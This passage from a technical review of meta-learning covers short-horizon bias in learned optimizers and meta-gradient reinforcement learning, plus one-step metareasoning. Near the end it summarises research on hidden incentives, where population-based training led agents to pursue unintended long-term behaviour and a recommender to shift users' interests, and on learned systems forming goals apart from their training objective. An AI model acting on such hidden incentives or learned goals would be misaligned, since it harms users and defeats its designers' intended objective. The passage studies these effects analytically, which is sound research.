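| small_fc with growing horizon and imitation | 72.25 | 67.46 |
| small_fc with ELO | 73.92 | 75.18 |
| Celo2 | 74.04 | 74.97 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.29 | 76.33 |

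ELO fixed small_fc's failure on the second network and improved Celo2 by one to two percentage points. These figures also reflect data augmentation, the random alteration of training images, because the team tuned its strength for each optimizer. The learned optimizers overfitted with the light augmentation that suited AdamW, so they needed stronger augmentation.

On GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, trained for about 19,000 steps, Celo2 with ELO reached the lowest loss, slightly ahead of Muon. The team had chosen the restart probability of 0.8 based on its result on this same task, which may have contributed to the small lead. On a separate 10,000-step test with small images, a probability of 0.1 gave the lowest loss. In an earlier version of the paper, Celo2 with ELO was about level with Muon on a model with 350 million parameters. On the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters and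 also trained for about 19,000 steps, Muon reached the lowest loss.

All of these runs, including those with small_fc, used a cosine learning-rate schedule with a tuned peak. ELO therefore leaves the main long-horizon decision, the choice of schedule, to the user, as Celo2 does. The results don't show whether longer meta-training would enable a learned optimizer to set its own schedule for a long run, as VeLO was designed to do.

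### What the restarted gradients estimate

The paper argues that restarts keep the meta-gradient unbiased. Its proof starts from the earlier result that PES is unbiased on a quadratic meta-objective. The paper concludes that this result still applies because it places no constraint on time, provided the buffer stores the complete PES state, including the sum of past perturbations. Setting that sum to zero at a restart would bring truncation bias back.

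The estimate is unbiased, but the quantity it estimates depends on the distribution of starting states. The proof assumes that the current meta-parameters produced the whole chain, but the stored state comes from earlier meta-parameters and partly from the expert, which was contributing to every step when the state arose. This is a larger version of the hysteresis described earlier. The oldest part of the state is at most 40 outer updates out of date in an ordinary 2,000-step run, but at least 400 in a chain that reaches step 20,000.

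The current optimizer, starting from random weights, might never reach such a state. The estimate is therefore at best unbiased for the loss that follows from the states in the buffer, not for the loss over a full run. The difference should shrink toward the end of meta-training, when the outer learning rate is low and the expert has almost no weight. Storing only one state also helps, and the team chose this buffer size partly to avoid old states.

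The way ELO selects states is a separate difficulty, and the proof doesn't address it. ELO chooses a state by looking at the losses, and the losses depend on the random perturbations. The perturbations behind a stored state may therefore no longer have the distribution that PES assumes. The two-segment example from the section on PES shows what can happen. The loss in the second segment was $-3\theta_1 + \theta_2$, and its contribution to the estimate averages

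$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)(-3\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2)\big]}{\sigma^2} = -3\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_1^2]}{\sigma^2} + 1 .$$

Normally $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_1^2] = \sigma^2$ and the result is −2, which is correct. But if large perturbations are more likely to make the loss rise, states with a large $\varepsilon_1$ enter the buffer more often. If $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_1^2]$ is $2\sigma^2$ for the states in the buffer, the result is −5. The sign is still right, but with many meta-parameters, selection could scale the estimate more in some directions than in others and so change its overall direction.

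Restarts can still be useful. The meta-objective sums the losses along each run, so when most runs begin late, fewer of those losses come from the early steps and the sum is closer to the final loss, which is usually the intended objective. A somewhat biased gradient of a better objective can be more useful than an unbiased gradient of a short-horizon one. But the case for ELO has to rest on its experiments, because the proof covers a simpler procedure than the one tested.

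### How much imitation contributes

The ablations cover only small_fc. Meta-training became unstable with restarts but no expert, so the effect of restarts alone could not be measured cleanly. With imitation but no restarts, the optimizer transferred well from tiny images to GPT-2 but still did worse late in the run. Adding restarts improved the later part. For small_fc, imitation therefore seems to account for most of the transfer to new tasks, while the longer runs add a further gain late in the run, as expected.

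The version of small_fc with a growing horizon also imitated Adam, but in separate phases that alternated with ordinary meta-training. Its horizon grew to 10,000 steps, which the team found the most stable after also trying 30,000. On ViT-B/16 it reached 67.46 per cent, far above plain small_fc but well below the 75.18 per cent with ELO. Imitation and longer runs together are evidently not enough unless they are combined in the right way, but the comparison changes both at once, so it can't separate their effects.

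The effect of restarts is harder to judge because ELO also uses a different distribution of run lengths. It draws the length of each individual run uniformly between 100 and 2,000 steps, whereas plain small_fc and Celo2 used the log-uniform distribution over the same range. The average length is 1,050 steps for ELO and about 630 for the other two, so ELO would train more on later steps even without its buffer.

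It is unclear whether Celo2, the stronger of the two optimizers, benefits from longer runs in meta-training. ELO first trains it to copy Muon, which Celo2's design makes easy, and on language models it then performs about as well as Muon or slightly worse. A good copy of Muon would do the same without having learned anything from long runs. The gains on ImageNet don't settle this, because the main comparison there was with AdamW, not Muon. Meta-training Celo2 to imitate Muon without any restarts would show how much the longer runs add.

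## Reinforcement-learning agents that tune their own learning rules

Researchers finished training the learned optimizers of the previous sections before anyone used them. Some reinforcement-learning agents instead adjust their learning rule during the only training run they get. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions, receives rewards and changes its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, to earn more. It maximizes the return

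$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ determines how much later rewards count. At 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its value, and at 0.9 for almost nothing. Designers usually want a far-sighted agent, but low discounts often make learning faster, especially early on, as Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The best discount therefore changes during training.

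Xu and colleagues let the agent find it by gradient descent. The agent updates its weights $w$ on one batch of experience, using its current meta-parameters $\theta$. These can be the discount, the weights of different terms in the loss, or parts of the update rule itself. It then measures the return of the updated policy on further experience, always with the same reference discount $\gamma'$, and differentiates this score through the update. If $f$ is the update, the derivative of the weights follows

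$$\frac{dw'}{d\theta} = \Big(I + \frac{\partial f}{\partial w}\Big)\frac{dw}{d\theta} + \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta} .$$

This is a more general form of the recursion from the first section. To save computation, Xu and colleagues replaced the factor $I + \partial f/\partial w$ with a single number $\mu$ between 0 and 1. At $\mu = 0$, which they say may often be sufficient, the calculation includes only the latest update. Their agent set a new record on Atari, a benchmark of 57 video games.

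Most later work also looks only one update ahead, according to *A Theoretical Understanding of Gradient Bias in Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2021). An agent with a single run can't complete it with one setting and then start over with another. Each additional update in the lookahead also requires more experience and makes the meta-gradient noisier.

Such a short lookahead is a particular problem for exploration. Suppose that acting more randomly lowers an agent's reward by 0.1 points per step for 100 steps, then leads it to a source that gives 1 extra point per step for the next 10,000. A score over the first 100 steps includes the 10-point loss but none of the later gain.

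*Bootstrapped Meta-Learning* (Flennerhag, Schroecker and colleagues, 2021) tested this on a 5×5 grid with two objects, one worth +1 and the other −1. The values swapped every 100,000 steps, and the agent had no memory, so it had to explore again after each swap. A small network set the strength of a bonus for random actions, based on recent rewards. With ordinary meta-gradients, the agent acted less and less randomly until it could no longer adapt, unless the designers also added a bonus for randomness to the outer objective. Differentiating through more updates brought no clear benefit.

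### Looking several updates ahead

Differentiating through more updates did help in the game of Snake, up to a point. In *One Step at a Time* (2021), Bonnet, Caron and colleagues used a 12×12 board on which the snake grows with every fruit it eats, so it has to plan further ahead to avoid hitting itself. The agent tuned its discount and three other settings. At each point in training, it simulated $n$ updates, differentiated through all of them, kept the first and discarded the rest. Changing $n$ therefore changed the meta-gradient but not how the agent itself learned.

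The table gives the return at the end of training, out of a possible 143, and the standard deviation of the meta-gradient relative to one-step lookahead.

| Updates in the lookahead | Final return | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed settings) | 67 | – |
| 1 | 85 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 114 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 97 | 8.6 |
| 10 | 86 | 23.5 |
| 3, mixed | 115 | 1.7 |
| 5, mixed | 113 | 2.6 |

The returns are averages over only three random seeds, and the one-step lookahead returns varied by 28 points, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Longer lookaheads also used more game experience for each update the agent kept.

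To separate bias from noise, the team used a chain of ten states in which the agent predicts rewards but takes no actions. Half the states give a reward of 0.1 and the other half give pure noise. When the team averaged 256 meta-gradients at every step, longer lookaheads led to faster learning and better predictions. The meta-gradient therefore improves with $n$ on average, and noise is probably why ten steps did badly in Snake. In a further test, bias fell and variance rose as $n$ increased, but the team measured bias against a 40-step meta-gradient, so some of that fall follows from the definition.

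Bonnet and colleagues suspect that part of the noise comes from products of Hessians, the same mechanism that made Metz and colleagues' meta-gradients explode. They assume the same Hessian at every step, which would make the noise grow exponentially. The Snake figures grow roughly as $n^{1.4}$, which doesn't look exponential. A longer lookahead also sums more terms, and if these are similar, that alone would multiply both the signal and its noise by about $n$. The Hessian products may therefore explain only the smaller part of the increase at these lengths.

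The mixed versions take a weighted average of the meta-gradients for 1 to $n$ updates, with less weight on the longer ones. With $n = 3$, this maintained the return and cut the standard deviation from 4.6 to 1.7.

### When the learning rule changes the data

In supervised learning, the optimizer has no influence on which training examples come next. An agent's policy determines what it experiences, so a change in the meta-parameters also changes the data for every later update. Most meta-gradient methods leave this effect out. Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022), in *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, write the full meta-gradient for an agent with a lifetime of $K$ updates as

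$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbb{E}\Bigg[\Bigg(\frac{dw_k}{d\theta}\,\nabla \log p(\tau; w_k) + \sum_{j<k} \frac{dw_j}{d\theta}\,\nabla \log p(D_j; w_j)\Bigg) R(\tau)\Bigg] .$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode played with the weights $w_k$, $R(\tau)$ is its return, $D_j$ is the batch of experience used for update $j$, and $p$ is the probability of that experience under the policy that collected it. The first term is the usual meta-gradient. The second is the sampling correction, which credits the meta-parameters for experience that led to better policies later.

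The correction is very noisy, and larger batches make it noisier, even though more data per update normally reduces noise. The correction multiplies each later return by a sum over the entire batch, and this sum has 100 times as much variance for 100 independent episodes as for one.

The team tested the correction on bandits, tasks in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The outer loop tuned one learning rate for the early part of the agent's life and another for the late part. Without the correction, the outer loop moved these rates away from their best values, even when it differentiated through the whole lifetime. This error is separate from both truncation and a short meta-objective. It can't occur in Bonnet and colleagues' chain of states, because the agent takes no actions there. It can occur in Snake, so their longer lookaheads in that game may have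 brought the estimated gradient closer to one that was wrong.

Vuorio and colleagues also found a mistake in the popular DiCE family of estimators, which insert an estimate of the Hessian of the agent's expected return. The agent actually updates on a finite sample, so the correct term is the derivative of that sampled update, which ordinary backpropagation already provides. The DiCE term adds bias in all but trivial cases.

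They mainly found that no estimator they tested was good enough to train complex learning rules. Using the full lifetime and the correction made the meta-gradient unbiased, but its variance was several orders of magnitude higher than that of a one-step estimate without the correction. Evolution strategies need no correction and can be less noisy over long lifetimes, but in a grid world similar to Flennerhag and colleagues', they learned quickly and then drifted away from the solution. The quality of the result in that task depended largely on the length of the backpropagation window. The correction seemed to help with short windows but made learning very slow with long ones. All the test problems were small, and the team had limited resources for tuning each method.

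### Training toward a target further ahead

Flennerhag and colleagues tried to lengthen the horizon without lengthening the backward pass. In their method, bootstrapped meta-gradients, the agent makes $K$ updates with its current rule, which gives weights $w_K(\theta)$. It continues with the same rule for another $L-1$ updates and finishes with one ordinary gradient step on the loss $\ell$:

$$\tilde w = w_{K+L-1} - \alpha \nabla \ell(w_{K+L-1}) .$$

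The outer loop treats $\tilde w$ as a fixed target and adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $\mu(\tilde w, w_K(\theta))$, where the matching function $\mu$ measures how far the agent is from the target after $K$ updates. The rule therefore learns to reach in $K$ updates what currently takes $K + L$, although backpropagation covers only the first $K$ updates. The experiments mostly used the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the matching function, which measures how different two policies' action probabilities are. With $L = 1$, a squared distance between weights and $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the method reduces to the ordinary meta-gradient.

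The noisy quadratic from the second section shows what a distant target can achieve. Suppose the only meta-parameter is the learning rate $\alpha$, $K$ is 1, the matching function is the squared distance, and all target steps use the same rate. Averaged over batches, direction $i$ contributes to the meta-gradient in proportion to

$$-\big[1 - (1-\alpha h_i)^L\big]\, h_i \big[A_i - \alpha h_i (A_i + \sigma_i^2)\big] .$$

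With $L = 1$, the first bracket is just $\alpha h_i$, and the contributions cancel at the greedy rate. As $L$ grows, the bracket approaches 1 in every direction, and they cancel at

$$\alpha = \frac{\sum_i h_i A_i}{\sum_i h_i^2 (A_i + \sigma_i^2)} ,$$

which has one power of curvature fewer than the greedy rate above and below the line. Steep directions then have less influence on the choice.

In the two-direction example, once the steep error is gone and the flat error is still at its starting value, the greedy rate is 0.0001. A very distant target gives 0.0098, close to the 0.01 that worked best after a final decay. But the target has to be distant enough for the flat direction to have moved noticeably. Ten target steps leave the rate at about 0.0001, a hundred raise it to 0.0004, and two hundred raise it to about 0.008.

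### The guarantee and the Atari result

Flennerhag and colleagues prove that their update can improve the agent, under several conditions. There must be no noise, $\alpha$ and the outer step size $\beta$ must be small, and the matching function must be differentiable and convex with a minimum of zero. The target must also lie in a suitable direction. Their example is a target a short way along the path on which changing the meta-parameters can lower the loss. The loss after $K$ updates then falls by approximately

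$$\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\,\mu(\tilde w, w_K) .$$

They also show that, with a suitably scaled target, this improvement can exceed that of an ordinary meta-gradient.

The theorem guarantees improvement only after the same $K$ updates, so it doesn't show that the method corrects short-horizon bias. In the quadratic example, raising the rate from 0.0001 to 0.0098 increases the expected loss after the next update but reduces it later. Correcting the bias can therefore require giving up the improvement that the theorem guarantees. The evidence for a longer effective horizon is experimental.

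On the grid with swapping rewards, the method with $K = 1$ and $L = 1$ had the same short-horizon bias as ordinary meta-gradients. With $L = 7$, the agent learned to explore more after each swap and less later, even though the outer objective included no bonus for randomness.

On Atari, the team modified STACX, an agent that already tuned its discount and many other settings with one-step meta-gradients. They trained agents on each of the 57 games for 200 million frames and reported the median score, with human performance as 100 per cent. Unmodified STACX reached about 350 per cent. With $L = 1$ and the same data, matching the policy raised the score to about 500 per cent, and also matching the agent's predictions of return raised it to about 520 per cent. With $L = 4$ and a slightly different gradient-clipping setting, the score was about 610 per cent, a record for agents that don't use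 a model of the game.

Most of the gain had little to do with the horizon. Flennerhag and colleagues attribute about 45 per cent of it to generating the target with RMSProp instead of plain gradient descent, 25 per cent to the matching function, and 30 per cent to the longer target. In the quadratic example, four steps would have made almost no difference, so even that 30 per cent may reflect consequences that appear within a few updates rather than slow ones. The additional target steps also used replayed experience that the agent didn't otherwise train on.

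### Errors that the target inherits

The target comes from the same learning rule that the outer loop is trying to correct. ELO's expert, described in the previous section, was an optimizer already known to work, but here the agent learns to match where its own rule would take it later. If that rule leads to a bad result, the outer loop rewards the agent for getting there faster.

Flennerhag and colleagues found this failure when they removed the final gradient step and used the learned rule for every step of the target. On the grid, the bonus for random actions rose to its maximum and performance collapsed. A slightly too large bonus may have made the target policy more random than the current one. The outer loop would then have raised the bonus to match the target, making the next target even more random. They report that the final gradient step was also crucial on Atari.

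The final step uses fixed settings chosen by the designers and ties the target to actual reward, but it is only one of the $L$ steps. In the experiments, the learned steps also followed reward because the agent tuned only the settings of a standard rule. If the rule were learned from scratch, nothing would ensure that its steps followed reward, and its targets would depend more heavily on the final step. A target that was too distant caused a milder problem on the grid by keeping the agent from adapting quickly.

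### A critic trained for the wrong discount

These agents usually train a critic, a network that predicts the return from each state. The outer objective uses the critic's predictions to account for rewards beyond the sampled experience. But the critic learns returns at the agent's current discount $\gamma$, while the outer objective is defined at the reference discount $\gamma'$. Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre (2022) showed in *Debiasing Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning by Learning the Outer Value Function* that this mismatch can make the agent permanently short-sighted.

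Suppose an agent can have 1 point now or 3 points after 50 steps. With a reference discount factor of $\gamma' = 0.99$, the later reward is worth $3 \times 0.99^{50}$, or about 1.8, so waiting is better. If the critic was trained at $\gamma = 0.95$ and the objective bootstraps from it after one step, the estimate falls to $3 \times 0.99 \times 0.95^{49}$, or about 0.24, because the reference discount applies to only one of the 50 steps. Taking the point now then appears better, so the meta-gradient favors a low discount factor, and a critic trained at that discount factor undervalues waiting even more.

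Bonnet, Midgley and Laterre tested this in a toy environment built around such choices, starting from a discount of 0.95. They gave the agent exact values instead of a trained critic, so only the mismatch could cause errors. Neither ordinary nor bootstrapped meta-gradients raised the discount, and the agents settled on the short-sighted policy. Bootstrapping uses a longer target, but this doesn't help if the target's final step relies on the wrong values.

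Their remedy is a second output on the critic network, trained at $\gamma'$ and used only in the outer objective. It adds little computation, and both methods solved the toy task with it. In Snake, the agent started from a deliberately poor discount of 0.8 and raised it faster with the second output, but it eventually reached the maximum return with or without it, so the failure in the toy task is an extreme case. The team suggests that the same bias may have contributed to the bootstrapped agent's below-human scores on three Atari games with long-delayed rewards, but didn't test this.

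### Rules discovered across many agents

The meta-parameters can also make up much more of the learning rule. *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (2020) used a neural network to generate the target for each of the agent's updates, and trained it during the run by differentiating through several updates. Another approach develops a rule across many agents and then applies it unchanged to new tasks. Each agent learns for a limited lifetime before a new one starts from scratch. Restarts let the rule be learned over more than one run, but short lifetimes can bring back short-horizon bias, as short practice runs did for learned optimizers. The outer loop usually truncates its meta-gradients here too, and Vuorio and colleagues name a 2020 system by Junhyuk Oh and colleagues as a practical success with this approach.

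Oh and others at Google DeepMind reported much stronger discovered rules in *Nature* in 2025. Their rule Disco57 reached an interquartile mean score (the average of the middle half of results) of 13.86 on Atari, ahead of earlier hand-designed rules, according to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026). The rule also worked on benchmarks not used to discover it, including the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, discovered using a more varied set of environments, did better still.

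The discovered rule looks ahead partly through predictions that the agent learns to make. Google DeepMind's *disco rl* page describes them as capturing events on "moderate time-scales", such as large rewards and how random the policy will be. These predictions can make a single update reflect later consequences, much as a critic does in a hand-designed rule. They lengthen the horizon in game time but don't by themselves make the outer loop account for effects that appear only after many more updates.

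The Atari score makes severe greediness unlikely, since a rule that improved agents quickly and then stalled would struggle to beat established ones. It doesn't show how much better a rule discovered over longer windows or lifetimes would be. Direct comparisons of ways to meta-learn such rules were also scarce until recently, as Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*

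## The stated meta-objective and the intended one

In some of the cases so far, a tuned schedule or learned optimizer did badly over a full run because meta-learning minimized the meta-objective its designers chose, but that objective was the wrong one. In others, the outer loop never minimized its meta-objective, and a better objective would not have helped.

### Four errors and how to tell them apart

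Four errors can produce the same bad result. The designers may write down a meta-objective that differs from the one they intended. The estimated meta-gradient may not follow the written objective. Outer training may stop before it reaches the minimum. An optimizer that does well on the problems it was trained on may fail on longer runs or new tasks.

The first three can be written as a sum. Let $S(\theta)$ be the stated objective and $D(\theta)$ the intended one, with minima at $\theta_S$ and $\theta_D$. Suppose that the outer loop, given unlimited updates with its own gradient estimator, would settle at $\theta_G$, and that in practice it stops at $\theta_{\text{end}}$. The total shortfall is then

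$$D(\theta_{\text{end}}) - D(\theta_D) = \big[D(\theta_{\text{end}}) - D(\theta_G)\big] + \big[D(\theta_G) - D(\theta_S)\big] + \big[D(\theta_S) - D(\theta_D)\big] .$$

The brackets give how much the intended score worsens because of stopping early, following a biased meta-gradient and using the wrong objective, in that order. Only the third term can never be negative, because stopping early or following a biased gradient can happen to improve the intended score. Errors can therefore cancel, and fixing one of them can make the optimizer worse.

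The two-direction quadratic from the second section shows how. Suppose the stated objective is the excess loss after 20 steps, the intended one is the excess loss after 200 steps followed by 20 small ones, and the outer loop starts from a learning rate of 0.01. As the outer loop lowers the rate, the stated score improves and the intended score gets worse. If it barely changes the rate, the stated score is 0.84 and the intended score is 0.04. If it lowers the rate to 0.004, the scores are 0.55 and 0.13. If it reaches the minimum of the stated objective, at a rate of about 0.0013, they are 0.51 and 0.31.

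A designer who records both scores can therefore learn a good deal by changing one thing at a time.

| Possible error | What to change | Sign of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | The thoroughness of outer training | The stated score improves while the intended score gets worse |
| Biased meta-gradient | Only the gradient estimator | The stated score improves |
| Outer training stopped short | The number of updates, the starting point or the outer optimizer | The stated score improves with the same estimator |
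| Poor generalization | The run length or the task, with the finished optimizer held fixed | The intended score is good on familiar runs and bad on others |

Metz and colleagues changed only the segment length in the experiment where truncation moved Adam's learning rate away from its best value. The score on the stated objective itself got worse during outer training, which a wrong objective can't explain. Comparing estimators is a less clean test because they usually differ in noise as well as bias. PES beat truncated evolution strategies on the same objectives even though its estimates are often noisier, so its lower bias is the likelier reason.

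Designers can check whether outer training stopped short of the optimum by comparing two very different searches. Metz and colleagues tuned their eight-setting Adam baseline by random search, which took about 100,000 inner training runs. They report that tuning it with their gradient-based method gave similar final performance for a similar amount of computation, which makes it less likely that either search stopped far from the optimum. For their learned optimizers, however, outer training from different random starting weights ended at noticeably different levels of performance, so some runs must have stopped short of what the same objective and estimator allowed.

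Generalization can also fail for reasons unrelated to run length. Grosse asks whether a result still holds when the inner run restarts from scratch. Outer loops often skip the restart to save computation and continue from the current weights after each change to the meta-parameters, so the weights still depend on earlier settings. Suppose the meta-parameter is a single training example for a linear regression, and the outer loop cycles it through several values. Under suitable conditions, the continuing weights come to fit all of them, whereas a fresh run on the last value would fit only that one. The designer can check for this by freezing the meta-parameters and training new weights.

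### The danger of weak outer training

Wu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that outer loops can minimize the wrong objective. Their experiments used exact meta-gradients to learn schedules, yet the schedules performed very well on short runs and very poorly on full ones.

Wu and colleagues also saw the reverse in some early explorations, where poor meta-optimization left the learning rate and momentum stuck at values that happened to work well. They call it dangerous to rely on this, because any improvement in the outer optimizer would then make training worse.

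They add that tuning the outer optimizer could become an indirect way of tuning the learning rate. Suppose a short objective makes the outer loop lower the learning rate by 1 per cent at every update. After 100 updates the rate is at 37 per cent of its initial value, and after 1,000 it is at about 0.004 per cent. A designer who tries several outer step sizes and keeps the one with the best final loss has in effect searched over learning-rate schedules by hand. The result is credited to the outer loop, although its objective would have led to a bad schedule with any larger step size.

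Grosse traces some reported successes to such weak outer training, but he names no papers on his slide, so the extent of the problem is hard to judge. In principle, a method is easy to check by running ten times as many outer updates. If it works because its objective is good, the result should stay the same or improve.

A learned optimizer may have no learning rate to monitor. Wu and colleagues point to Adagrad, a hand-designed optimizer that divides each step by the square root of the sum of all past squared gradients. If the gradients stay about the same size, this sum grows in proportion to the number of steps $t$, so the steps shrink as $1/\sqrt t$ without an explicit schedule. A learned optimizer could encode a greedy schedule in the same way, and its designers would notice only if they measured the size of its updates.

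### Training loss or validation loss

The stated objective can also measure the loss on the wrong data. Metz and colleagues trained one version of their learned optimizer to minimize the inner network's training loss and another to minimize its loss on validation data, which the inner network doesn't train on. They tested both on tasks with image classes absent from meta-training.

The version trained on training loss reduced that loss faster than existing methods but did poorly on test loss. The team expected this because the outer training never used validation data, so nothing penalized overfitting. The version trained on validation loss was about as fast as the hand-designed methods on test loss and reached a lower minimum in the time allowed. It also did better at training a six-layer network on MNIST, a task unlike those it was trained on.

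Changing the data used to compute the score, while keeping the optimizer design and training method the same, changed the outcome in the expected direction. This supports the view that the outer loop was minimizing the objective its designers had specified. The comparison with hand-designed methods was also fair in this respect, because the team tuned the Adam baseline separately for each kind of loss.

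The horizon does not explain this result, since both versions were meta-trained on runs of 10,000 steps. A longer horizon would not have exposed the network's overfitting to the outer loop. If every batch is fresh, as in the noisy quadratic, training loss and validation loss measure the same thing, so the choice between them hardly matters. A long-horizon training objective can then be close to the intended one, but not when a network passes over a small dataset many times.

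Validation loss also has limits as an objective, and the score was still averaged over the run. Metz and colleagues suspected that more regularization in both the learned optimizer and the baseline would further improve validation performance.

### When the outer loop doesn't minimize its objective

Truncation is the main reason not to describe all of this as faithful optimization of a badly chosen objective. With truncated gradients, an outer loop can move away from the minimum of a good full-length objective, as happened with Adam's learning rate. PES can correct this without changing the objective.

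Even so, the outer loop may be minimizing something. Grosse works this out for meta-parameters that change where the inner run ends up, such as the training data. The exact meta-gradient then involves $H^{-1}$, the inverse of the Hessian of the inner loss, which determines how far the solution moves when the loss changes. Computing the inverse is impractical for a large network, so a common approximation sums a series and stops after $K$ terms. For a learning rate $\alpha$ below one over the highest curvature,

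$$\alpha \sum_{k=0}^{K} (I - \alpha H)^k \approx (H + \eta I)^{-1}, \qquad \eta = \frac{1}{\alpha K} .$$

The right-hand side is the exact inverse for an inner problem with an added penalty $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2$, which keeps the weights near their current values $w_0$. Stopping the series early is therefore roughly equivalent to differentiating this penalized problem exactly.

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $K = 1{,}000$, $\eta$ is 0.01. The approximation then gives 99 per cent of the true response in a direction with curvature 1, but only about 1 per cent in a direction with curvature 0.0001. As a result, the outer loop works almost as if the inner weights could not move in flat directions. Backpropagating through a short unroll has a similar effect. A greedy learning rate also makes too little progress in flat directions, but in that case the cause is that the objective itself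 ends before the progress matters.

Grosse warns that meta-parameters learned this way might do badly with a different inner optimizer or with more inner steps. A failure on long runs that looks like poor generalization can therefore come from the gradient estimator.

With truncated gradients, the outer loop sometimes minimizes a wrong objective that nobody wrote down. With many meta-parameters, however, there may be no objective that it minimizes.

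### Hidden incentives

An outer loop can also change behavior when the reward stays the same. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the current round's reward by half a point and raises the next round's by a full point. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The designers set the discount factor to zero, so the agent should maximize only the current round's reward and defect.

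The agents almost always defected when trained without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of agents from the best fifth and randomly changes their learning rates. The method scored each agent by its reward in the last round of the interval, where a steady cooperator gets 0 and a steady defector gets −0.5, so cooperators survived. With large populations, the supposedly short-sighted agents often cooperated.

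Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and they describe the outer loop as revealing it. They conclude that the specification includes the choice of learning algorithm as well as the performance measure. The truncation experiments support this, since with the same 10,000-step objective, Adam's learning rate rose or fell depending on the segment length.

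The mismatch in the game is the opposite of short-horizon bias. The game's intended behavior was short-sighted and the outer loop lengthened the horizon, whereas the designers of an optimizer want a long horizon and get a short one. *IID vs Myopia* points out that a short-sighted objective can be legitimate, for example in a system that should make predictions without manipulating anyone. The two cases also differ in what the outer loop can change. Population-based training copies the agents' weights, so it selects policies directly, while the outer loop in the schedule experiments could adjust only two settings.

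A longer horizon doesn't fully explain the cooperation either, because it also appeared when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection then favored cooperation through a correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round and so starts from a better position. In a control experiment with no outer loop and a discount of zero, agents trained by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating in three of five runs. Another control, closer to the cases in this report's earlier sections, replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used a standard policy-gradient method to maximize the summed reward over the interval. In that control, cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

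Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the agents through several copies of the environment, so the benefit of an agent's cooperation goes to the next agent. This brought cooperation down to near its original level in most settings. Truncated evolution strategies do something similar by accident, because resetting every copy to the same saved state hides the later effects of each copy's earlier perturbations. This removes a long-term incentive that the designers of a learned optimizer need, whereas the one removed in the game was unwanted. Context swapping didn't work in a simulated news recommender, where population-based training had improved accuracy but also made users' interests drift faster.

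### Learned goals

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two ways a trained system can depart from its designers' wishes. The training objective may differ from what the designers want. Training may also produce a system that searches for good outputs using its own learned objective, which may differ from the training objective.

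When short-horizon bias comes from a short meta-objective, the problem is a wrong training objective. The experimental results can be explained without a learned goal. A learning rate is a number, and the optimizer of Metz and colleagues is a fixed function that turns gradients into updates. The term "learned optimizer" can be confusing here because Hubinger and colleagues use "optimizer" to mean a system that searches through possibilities and compares them by an objective it represents internally. An update rule can lower a loss without any such search or comparison.

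Describing a greedy update rule as wanting quick progress predicts nothing that the short-horizon objective doesn't already explain. Failures on longer runs can also be explained without a learned goal. When VeLO was run past its planned number of steps, the loss tended to diverge slowly, which looks more like a function receiving unfamiliar inputs than competent pursuit of another aim. These cases are therefore evidence about badly chosen training objectives, and very little evidence about whether training gives systems goals of their own.

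### One-step metareasoning

The idea of valuing a step as if it were the last predates learned optimizers. Metareasoning is the problem of deciding which computations are worth doing before acting, such as which moves a chess program should examine further. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1989) valued each search step on the assumption that no other would follow. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), the early definition of a computation's value was broader. It was the expected improvement from doing the computation and continuing optimally afterwards, minus the cost of the whole sequence.

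Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, show that the one-step rule tends to stop too early, because changing a decision often takes more than one computation. In their simplest model, suppose one option succeeds with a known probability of 0.7 and another with an unknown probability, with all values equally likely. The unknown option's expected success rate is 0.5. One successful simulation raises it only to 2/3, so no single simulation can change the choice and the one-step rule stops immediately. Two successes in a row, which have a probability of 1/3, raise it to 3/4. If each simulation reduces the payoff by 0.001, running one and continuing to a second only after a success gains about 0.015 on average.

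The rule can err only by stopping too early. Hay and colleagues prove that the best policy continues computing whenever the rule does. They also prove that stopping is correct if the rule would also stop in every state that further computation could reach. This condition fails in the example, because the rule would run another simulation after one success.

In a test with 25 options, the one-step rule soon reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice, and its performance leveled off. A rule that looked ahead to any number of further simulations did significantly better, even though it considered simulations of only one option at a time.

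A one-step rule can still be useful. Russell and Wefald showed that their assumption does not hold in general, yet their Othello program soundly beat standard alpha-beta search while examining significantly fewer positions. Similarly, hypergradient descent improves on badly chosen learning rates without finding the best schedule. In both cases, success against a simpler method is weak evidence of how much looking further ahead would help.

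The one-step rule most closely resembles truncation, because it approximates a value that includes all later computations but leaves those computations out. By contrast, the short objective used by Wu and colleagues never included the later steps.

The one-step rule in metareasoning also fails by a different mechanism from the one on the noisy quadratic. In metareasoning, simulations have no value until there are enough of them to change a decision, so the rule can fail with a single uncertain option and no conflict. On the quadratic, every step along the flat direction lowers the expected loss a little right away, and the bias comes from a conflict with the steep direction.
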